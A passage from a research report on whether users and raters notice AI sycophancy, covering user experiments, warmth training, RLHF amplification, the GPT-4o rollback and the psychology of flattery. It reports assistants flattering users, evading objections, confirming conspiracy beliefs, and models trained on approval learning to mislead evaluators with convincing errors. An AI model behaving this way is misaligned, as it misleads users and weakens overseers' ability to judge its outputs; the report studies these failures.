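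On average, people put these levels in the right order. Their ratings of sycophancy rose most sharply between the affirmative replies, which offered polite and limited support, and the sycophantic ones, which took the user's side with strong praise. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and then declined, most clearly in workplace conflicts. Perceived warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level too. But in conflicts over personal relationships, it rose again for the most effusive replies, perhaps because people there took extravagant support as kindness.

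These results don't show whether people were responding to a reply's tone or its content, because replies at higher levels both praised the user more and took their side more fully. No reply took the user's side completely in a neutral tone, as Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot did. People's answers to the six questions also rose and fell together, so the scale gives a single suspicion score that doesn't separate suspicion of the praise from suspicion of the judgment behind it.

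Rating a written scenario is also easier than judging one's own conversation. Yu and Rau's participants could compare several replies at different levels, and they knew from the questions what to look for. A person asking about a real quarrel usually has neither kind of help.

Real replies may be subtler than the ones people identified most easily. Yu and Rau had ten recent models answer 20 real conflicts and had the models score the replies on the same seven-point scale. Average scores were mostly low to moderate, with the most sycophantic models averaging a little above 4.3.

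### When an assistant sounds closer than it is

Users can also make the opposite mistake and think an assistant agrees with them when it is arguing against them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 452 spoken conversations with GPT-4o, averaging about ten minutes, in which people in the United Kingdom discussed whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke with an assistant instructed to maintain one of these positions, and others with an assistant that had no assigned position. Another group only recorded their own views, bringing the total to 616 people.

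The researchers distinguished what the assistant argued from how it handled the conversation. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label each conversation as sycophantic or not. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the assistant openly agreed with the user, or if it disagreed so softly or indirectly that it left the user's opinion effectively unchallenged. About nine in ten conversations met this standard, though some of them probably contained no more than ordinary politeness.

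Participants in the conversations labelled sycophantic felt more aligned with the assistant, by 2.65 points, and found it more pleasant and more persuasive. Sycophancy was more strongly linked to perceived alignment when the assistant had a position to defend. But it had no detectable relation to how much people changed their minds (−0.05 points, standard error 0.25). The assistant's assigned position did affect opinions. Compared with people who only recorded their views, those who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale, and those who heard the opposite moved 0.38 points the other way.

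An accommodating assistant may therefore feel like an ally while its arguments lead the user to a different view. The evidence is only correlational, because Frantzi and colleagues did not assign people to sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations. An assistant may be more accommodating toward people who already share its position. The study also had only a few dozen non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

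Participants also seem to have missed some evasions. When the assistant argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons given by 92% of users who agreed with it but only about 25% of those who disagreed. It changed the subject to avoid answering an argument in 55% of these conversations, compared with 27% or fewer under the other instructions. People felt less aligned with this assistant and enjoyed the conversation less, but they rated the assistant about as persuasive as the others. They seem to have reacted more to the disagreement than to the weak answers.

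Naveed and Fain's tests show how little tone can reveal about content. Their mildly and strongly sycophantic assistants both validated users in 94% of replies and used indirect language in about 90%, so a user who counted reassuring phrases would have found them about equally sycophantic. But the strong version accepted the user's framing of a problem in 72% of replies, compared with 59% for the mild one. In the test with repeated pushback, the mild version ended with the correct answer 44.7% of the time and the strong one only 8.7%.

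People can notice agreement even without cues from tone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants told apart chatbots that had identical instructions on tone and style. Missing facts are harder to notice than agreement, and they may influence people more, since Rathje and colleagues traced the change in people's political opinions to one-sided facts.

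### Is warmth a warning sign?

If warm assistants are more sycophantic, users could treat warmth as a warning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this link on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They trained each one on 3,667 chatbot replies that a model had rewritten in a warmer style while keeping their content, and tested it on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

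The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average, which is less than the 10 to 30 points reported in the article's abstract. The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion or social cue, widening the gap to 11.9 points even when the user stated no belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a wrong belief.

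An effect of this size matters to a developer with millions of users, but it gives an individual user little help in judging a reply. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's wrong belief in 30 of 100 conversations and the warm version does so in 41, which roughly fits the reported figures. A user who sees all 200 replies and flags every warm one as sycophantic would catch 41 of the 71 sycophantic replies (58%) and wrongly flag 59 of the 129 others (46%). This gives a d′ of about 0.3, lower than Ana's, so warmth is a real but weak cue here.

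Researchers also disagree about whether warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, which suggests that training alone did not cause the errors. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing their tone. These models often got worse by at least as much as those trained on warm rewrites. For example, a small Llama model's accuracy on a test of common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either kind of training.

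Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which may be easier to damage, and Ibrahim and colleagues also saw their smallest model lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test can't settle the question because their models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time before the training, which left little room for an increase.

Other ways of making a model friendly have mixed effects. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. But one model showed the opposite pattern, and most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one.

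Warmth is even less useful as a cue if nearly every assistant is warm. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and scored sycophancy separately from failure to give warranted emotional support. Sycophancy was common, but seven of the eight models failed to give warranted support in at most 5.5% of cases. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all of them, but seven also withheld warranted support more often. A cooler manner may therefore accompany less sycophantic answers, but it can also mean that the user isn't getting support they have good reason to want.

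### How the cues compare

No experiment in this report measured both how easily people notice a cue and how well that cue separates sycophantic answers from straight ones, so the ratings below are rough judgments.

| Cue | How visible | How informative | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish praise | High | Moderate; misses sycophancy in a neutral tone | Readers trusted fawning chatbots less (Rehani and colleagues) |
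| Warmth or enthusiasm | High, but often welcome | Low | Warm training raised errors (Ibrahim and colleagues); the cause is disputed (Shi and colleagues) |
| Agreement with the user | High when someone asks about it | Low alone, since the user may be right | Readers noticed it, but it had almost no relation to trust (Rehani and colleagues) |
| A change of position | Low to moderate; requires an earlier position | High if the user gave no new evidence or argument | Ratings of 4.58 and 4.01 for chatbots that did and didn't shift (Sun and Wang) |
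| Acceptance of the user's framing | Probably low | Moderate to high if the framing is doubtful | Differed between two assistants that users rated alike (Naveed and Fain) |
| Missing counterarguments or evaded objections | Low | High if serious objections exist | Evasive assistants seemed about as persuasive as others (Frantzi and colleagues) |

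## Do the people whose ratings train assistants catch it?

Developers train new models on comparisons made by paid raters and on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. If these people miss sycophancy, or notice it and like it, their ratings can make the next version more sycophantic for everyone who uses it.

### How approval becomes behaviour

Developers usually train assistants on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a language model that can already write replies. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score replies by how likely raters are to prefer them. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

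A rater who recognises that a reply endorses a mistake can mark it down. If the rater doesn't notice, they judge the reply on its other qualities, such as how pleasant and convincing it is, and may rate a sycophantic reply higher for being agreeable.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can enlarge a small bias in these choices. A standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

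P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is the training pressure, and a higher β lets the assistant move further from the original model in pursuit of high scores.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30 of 100 replies and corrects it in the other 70. For simplicity, assume all endorsements get one score and all corrections get another. If raters pick the endorsement 60% of the time, the endorsement score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

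| Raters pick the endorsement | Endorsements after mild training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 11% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 59% |

With strong training, a modest preference among raters for replies that endorse the user's view nearly doubles the rate of sycophancy. If raters can't tell the replies apart and choose at random, the rate stays at 30%. So sycophancy persists when raters fail to detect it, but it increases only if something about the sycophantic replies appeals to them.

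Real scores vary among both endorsements and corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation pressure, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can raise the overall rate of endorsement even if corrections score higher on average. In their computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

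Some sycophancy comes from sources other than ratings, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before any assistant training to final release. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the versions with no assistant training shifted toward B, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These versions largely kept their answers when someone merely objected to them, but every later version gave in more often than the model it came from.

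Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from the text models first learn from, while giving in to an objection comes from later training. Later training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from preferences, so Yao and colleagues' results don't show that raters alone cause models to give in.

### Paid raters and convincing mistakes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what raters rewarded, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset of raters' choices collected by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the comparisons to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no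 single feature changed a reply's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues tested replies that agreed with a user against truthful ones, using prompts in which the user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison was lopsided because only the sycophantic reply included an explanation. When the correction also explained the error, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

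Crowd-workers also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user in the prompt, so the reply wasn't flattering them. They also couldn't use the internet or any other source to check facts. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that people struggle to recognise false answers than that they like being told they are right.

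Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly slanted its feedback toward users' preferences and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of several replies from an older model, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. The preference model also chose less sycophantic replies when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring. It could evidently distinguish some sycophantic replies from truthful ones, but its ordinary scores gave the distinction too little weight.

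Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. Their evaluators judged whether answers were correct, so the study concerns convincing mistakes in general rather than sycophancy toward a user's beliefs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

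| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgments on the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, from two simple automatic tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

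Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, though the answers were barely more correct than before. In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators weren't slacking.

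When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the imperfect reward. The models were small and people had little time to judge each answer, so the results may apply less well to current assistants. But many of the people who supply preference data are untrained and spend even less time on each judgment.

Neither study asked raters whether a reply was slanted toward someone's beliefs. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complain that sycophancy research "does not evaluate human perception". This is a fair criticism of the research on raters, though too sweeping for the whole field, given experiments such as Bo and colleagues' on debugging. We know something about which wrong answers raters approve, but very little about why they reject others.

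### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's first explanation, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, and that changes to memory and newer training data may also have contributed.

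OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

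The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had been sharing examples. In one, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, ChatGPT called a joke business selling excrement on a stick "genius" and, according to the title of the user's post, recommended investing $30,000.

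Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the episode is weaker evidence that experts can detect sycophancy than it seems. The testers noticed a change in manner but didn't identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so we have one partial detection and no false-alarm rate. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common during development, that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, and that relying on their impressions feels risky.

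The users' ratings failed for a simpler reason. They measured whether people liked the model, and people did. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If a friendlier manner slightly improves thousands of ordinary conversations, a few disastrous replies to people in difficulty will barely change the average.

Public release also made it easier for users to compare responses. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT praises has little way of knowing whether the praise is deserved, but has good reason to doubt it after seeing ChatGPT praise an absurd plan in the same terms. This resembles the counterfactual test, because other people's conversations show users answers they wouldn't see in their own. Such comparisons may help explain why the problem became obvious within days although the trial had looked favourable, but OpenAI doesn't say what users complained about or how many complaints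 there were.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting expert concerns block a launch even when user ratings are good.

### What ordinary users reward

Naveed and Fain's policy discussions show that people can rate a less accurate assistant more highly, even under controlled conditions. The version instructed to put accuracy first kept its correct answers under pushback far more often than the other three. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, so the instructions hadn't changed how much the model knew. Yet participants gave the accurate version the lowest average rating for respect, 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. Satisfaction was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the unmodified model.

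Training a model on these ratings would make its manner less like the accurate version's. But it wouldn't clearly make the model more sycophantic than the unmodified one, since participants rated the unmodified model no worse than the two more sycophantic versions. Ratings might therefore keep an assistant sycophantic without making it increasingly so.

It is less clear whether the participants lost anything by preferring the agreeable versions. They changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the unmodified model, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

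In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accurate version added the most words, but their final emails were no better. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5, and the average scores for the four versions, adjusted for first drafts, were within 0.05 points of one another. The emails were fairly easy to write, so there was little room for better criticism to help.

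*Who's in Charge?* looks at ratings of real conversations, some of which had serious consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could undermine a person's judgment, which they call disempowerment potential. They looked separately at the potential for users to form distorted beliefs about reality, to hand over moral judgments to the assistant, and to hand over personal decisions or actions. Distorted beliefs were the most common type of severe potential, found in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and sycophantic validation was the most frequent way it arose. In some cases, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them.

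The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types. When the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Ratings were still above average if users had come to believe something false.

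The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, because they counted expressions of regret as signs of harm. The continued approval of false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that many of these people never realised the assistant had misled them. Still, people who click the rating buttons may not be typical users, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

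A developer can also filter out some of this bias before it reaches the assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a recent Anthropic preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. So the model didn't reproduce the clear preference in users' clicks, but it didn't correct the problem either. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models without disappearing.

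### Might raters know and not mind?

People may also knowingly approve of agreeable answers. Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want comfort, know they're getting it, and rate the answer highly for that reason. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in their study could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In the conversations they examined, users often asked directly for a verdict or a script and seldom pushed back.

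Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation fairly well. Their participants discussed matters of opinion, so they had little reason to value an assistant for sticking to a correct answer. They may simply have wanted a more respectful conversation, and it left them no worse off on most of the outcomes measured. The researchers say their results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

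An informed preference for comfort over criticism can't explain Wen and colleagues' results, however. Their evaluators had to say whether an answer was correct, earned more when they were right, and had no personal stake in the answer. They accepted more wrong answers after the model's training because they couldn't tell that those answers were wrong. Nor does such a preference explain why people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving Claude good ratings, since a person can't believe a conspiracy theory while recognising that it's false.

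The regretted messages are harder to interpret. Some users sent a relative or former partner a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude that the words hadn't been theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. This suggests that their earlier approval was poorly informed, but people also regret choices they made with full knowledge of the risks. Experiments that let users choose among several chatbot styles leave it similarly unclear what users knew when they chose.

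The evidence that people fail to notice when an assistant is telling them what they want to hear is strongest for difficult factual questions. The explanation that they notice and prefer it anyway is most plausible when they are discussing opinions or reacting to tone. Personal advice probably involves both. A person may want support and know they are getting it, yet not realise how much the assistant has left out to provide it.

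A reward model can't distinguish these motives, because a user who wanted comfort and a user who was fooled give the same thumbs-up. More time and better fact-checking would help raters who miss errors, but would do little about raters who recognise an agreeable answer and prefer it. For them, a developer could ask later how the advice turned out. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Even that would miss some of the worst cases, since the Claude users who had come to believe something false, and appeared to have acted on it, were still satisfied.

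## Why does welcome advice get so little scrutiny?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found four reasons people so readily accept compliments and agreeable claims. Praise feels good, so people have little motive to question it. They also check unwelcome conclusions more carefully than welcome ones, tend to see those who agree with them as objective, and presume that most of what they hear is honest. All four reasons may apply to conversations with a chatbot, but they lead to different predictions about whether an outsider reading the same conversation would notice more than the user does.

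### What flattery does to its target

Ingratiation means trying to get someone to like you, for example by flattering them or agreeing with them. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* summarises why it works, according to Edward Jones, the social psychologist who wrote the founding book on the subject. The flatterer wants something and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to question the flattery. Flatterers may not notice their own insincerity. Onlookers usually notice it, especially when the flatterer depends on the target, as an employee depends on a boss.

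*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that ingratiation slightly improved people's evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects also depended on how transparent the ingratiation seemed and on whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker. If the same holds for assistants, praise should increase how much users like an assistant more than it improves their opinion of its competence.

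Vonk's own experiments, published in 2002, found that targets of flattery judged the flatterer more kindly than onlookers did. The usual explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) notes in its review of this research that most people already have a positive image of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them and they often don't ask why someone offered it. By this account, a user whose essay an assistant calls insightful will accept the praise because it matches what they already believed or hoped, though they would read someone else's essay more carefully.

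Flattery can prompt self-enhancement even when it comes from a computer. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received generic feedback. People who knew the praise was empty were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer and the interaction than those who received generic feedback. They responded similarly to the people who believed the praise.

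People in this experiment already knew about the flattery, so a failure to detect it can't explain its influence. Vonk's students likewise tended to like their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*. A chatbot user is in a weaker position than either group, because today's assistants praise particular sentences and ideas, and no one tells the user that the praise is empty.

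But the experiment had only 41 people in three groups, so it could reveal only large effects and can't establish that empty and sincere praise work equally well. Later results are mixed. In *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, Qu, Ling and colleagues (2015) describe one follow-up in which flattery from a computer worked only on people with a lot of computer experience, and another in which it improved people's impressions of the computer more generally. People also don't treat computers exactly like other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz found that participants put more effort into building a relationship when they believed they were talking to a person, although everyone was talking to a computer.

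### Checking bad news harder than good news

Much of what assistants say in a user's favour is agreement rather than praise, such as confirming that the landlord is wrong or that the diet works. Research on confirmation bias is more relevant to these answers.

For the best-known experiment, described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. Both sides still found the study that supported their own view more convincing, taking its results at face value and looking for faults in the other.

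In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, rebutted them more extensively, and as a result judged them to be weaker. Participants were able to criticise arguments, but did so mainly when they disliked them.

People tend to question unwelcome information more than welcome information, which Peter Ditto and David Lopez called motivated scepticism. In a 1992 paper, they reported giving students a saliva test for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. The researchers told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated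 it less accurate and thought of more reasons why it might have gone wrong, such as an unusual night's sleep or a change in diet.

It is reasonable to double-check a surprising result, but checking only unwelcome results leads to biased conclusions even if every check is fair. Suppose an assistant endorses a doubtful plan for a café in 40 of 100 fresh conversations. A user who accepts the first endorsement, but opens one new conversation after a rejection, will end up with an endorsement 64% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4). With a third attempt, the figure rises to 78%. After consulting the assistant three times, the user may feel they have been unusually thorough. If they argue with the assistant in the same conversation instead, the bias could be even larger, because many models change their answers after repeated objections.

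The replication problem in research on confirmation bias concerns what happens after people have judged the evidence. Lord and colleagues also reported polarisation, meaning that each side became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence, but they measured it by asking the students how much their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found a substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues, as well as polarisation in people's own reports of change. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study, concluded that real polarisation occurs but is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are people with no firm opinion forming one. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash against unwelcome evidence. People on both sides moved in the direction of the information they received.

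So we can be fairly confident that users will think a welcome answer is better argued than an equally good unwelcome one. But an honest answer may still influence them. A user may complain about an assistant's objections to the café, rate the conversation poorly and still become somewhat less sure of the plan.

### Why agreement looks like objectivity

Lee Ross, one of the researchers behind the death-penalty experiment, later developed the idea of naive realism with Andrew Ward. People tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so they expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. Because they expect agreement, they don't look for an explanation when they get it, but when someone disagrees, they suspect that the person is uninformed, irrational or biased.

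This makes a chatbot seem impartial when it agrees with the user and biased when it disagrees, an asymmetry that Rathje and colleagues found in political conversations. Being sure he is right is enough to give Eli, the imaginary user, this habit, even if he isn't vain or looking for comfort.

People also have trouble seeing this tendency in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, students who had rated themselves as better than average on several traits read a description of how people tend to overrate themselves. Even then, 63% said their ratings had been objective, and another 13% thought they had been too modest. In 2021, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison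 with larger samples and again found that people saw more bias in others than in themselves.

Pronin's explanation is that people look for their own biases by introspection but judge other people by what they do. They search their thoughts for a wish to reach a particular conclusion, find none and decide they were being fair. A user may therefore accept that sycophantic assistants mislead users in general but see no sign of being misled themselves. This could be why knowing about sycophancy in general did so little to help Bo and colleagues' students notice it.

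Naive realism may also make straight answers seem biased. In 1985, Robert Vallone, Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. If users react to assistants in the same way, they will see a balanced answer as hostile, and a developer who removes sycophancy may get complaints about bias.

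When people describe a quarrel, they seem to make nearly the opposite mistake, since Cheng and colleagues noted that people often take neutral replies as quiet approval. This may be because Vallone's students were committed partisans who had heard the other side's case many times and knew what they thought the reports left out. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister, by contrast, has usually told only their own side, so a reply that raises no objection can sound like support. Naive realism alone doesn't predict which way people will misjudge a neutral answer.

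### How far lie detection is a guide

Research on lie detection gives a rough estimate of how well people judge honesty. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

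If a lie is the signal to detect, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 39%. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, less than half of Ana's 0.51. The response bias, c, is about 0.18, which means people were mildly reluctant to call anyone a liar.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains this lack of scrutiny with his truth-default theory. People presume that others are honest and usually don't consider that they might be deceived until something prompts them to. Possible prompts are an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from a third party. The presumption is mostly useful, because most of what people hear is honest.

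A sycophantic assistant provides few of these cues. It has no obvious motive, since it isn't after a promotion or a loan, though its developer may profit when users come back. It sounds fluent whatever it says, and it contradicts itself only if it changes its position during the conversation. The remaining cues are conflicts with known facts, as in Carro's experiment, and warnings from third parties, as when users shared GPT-4o's odd replies.

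Chris Street disputes that people believe statements by default. He argues that they use the best information they have, and rely on the general context when a statement itself offers few clues. A context that suggests dishonesty would then make them suspicious of everything they are told. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, whether or not it was sycophantic.

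The comparison between lies and sycophancy is imperfect. A liar knows the truth and tries to hide it, whereas an assistant may not intend to deceive. Du and colleagues argue that AI systems lack intentions and conscious goals altogether. A sycophantic answer can also be accurate, so the user has to apply the counterfactual test, which is harder than judging whether one sentence is true.

Users of a text-based assistant can't look for a nervous face or listen for an unsteady voice. This may matter less than one would expect, because the face alone isn't much help even with human liars. Bond and DePaulo found that people were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

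The 54% figure may be too high for users of assistants. Participants in lie-detection experiments know that some of the statements are lies, and they seldom care which ones. Chatbot users typically get no such warning and would like the answer to be true. However, the 54% figure comes from people who judged a statement once and couldn't investigate it. Users of assistants can do things that are impossible with a human liar, such as starting again with an assistant that has no memory of the first conversation.

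### Why an outsider may see more

Vonk found that onlookers judged flatterers more harshly than the people being flattered did, and in Bo and colleagues' study, an outside expert noticed validation that most of the students had missed. Self-enhancement easily explains the difference, because an outsider receives no praise and has no quarrel to win.

People may also miss flattery because they are busy. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied shoppers' reactions to salespeople. A customer has to keep up a conversation and make a decision, which leaves less attention for considering what the salesperson wants. Busy customers and unoccupied onlookers both took the salesperson's ulterior motive into account when it was obvious, but when it was less obvious, the customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. Bo and colleagues' students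 were similarly busy, since they were repairing a program while they chatted.

But suspicion doesn't always take much effort. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) had people read short descriptions, including one of a man who volunteers to help paint his boss's house. Based on the results, they argue that readers can infer an ulterior motive as spontaneously as they infer any other trait. If so, attention matters most when the motive is hard to see, as it usually is with an assistant.

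Motivated scepticism and naive realism both depend on what a person believes, so an outsider who shares the user's belief should also miss the slant. A friend who also thinks the landlord is a crook should find the assistant's answer as fair as the tenant does. The landlord's brother would notice the slant at once, but he would probably think an impartial answer was slanted too.

The presumption of honesty alone can't explain an outsider's advantage, because outsiders presume honesty too. They would do better only if something prompted them to doubt, and in the research on assistants something usually did. For example, Bo and colleagues' expert and Rehani and colleagues' readers were asked directly about validation or agreement.

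| Explanation | Who should miss the sycophancy | Evidence it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | The person whom the answer praises or vindicates | Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no stake in the answers but accepted many wrong ones |
| Motivated scepticism and naive realism | Anyone who shares the user's belief | The same evaluators had no prior view to defend |
| Limited attention | Anyone busy with another task | The evaluators had nothing else to do, and the readers among them used all their time |
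| Presumption of honesty | Everyone, until something prompts doubt | Vonk's targets and onlookers judged the same flatterer differently |

No single explanation covers all of these results. The presumption of honesty and the difficulty of the task seem to best explain why people without a stake in the answer miss convincing factual errors. Self-enhancement and prior belief matter more when the answer concerns the user's own conduct or opinions. These factors can add up, so a person asking about their own quarrel probably has the fewest reasons to become suspicious.

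The outsider's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because harsher judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. HKUST (2016), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta on shoppers who overhear a salesperson complimenting another customer. Even sincere compliments, given after the sale, left onlookers with mixed feelings, partly because of envy. An envious onlooker may call a compliment insincere without noticing anything wrong with it.

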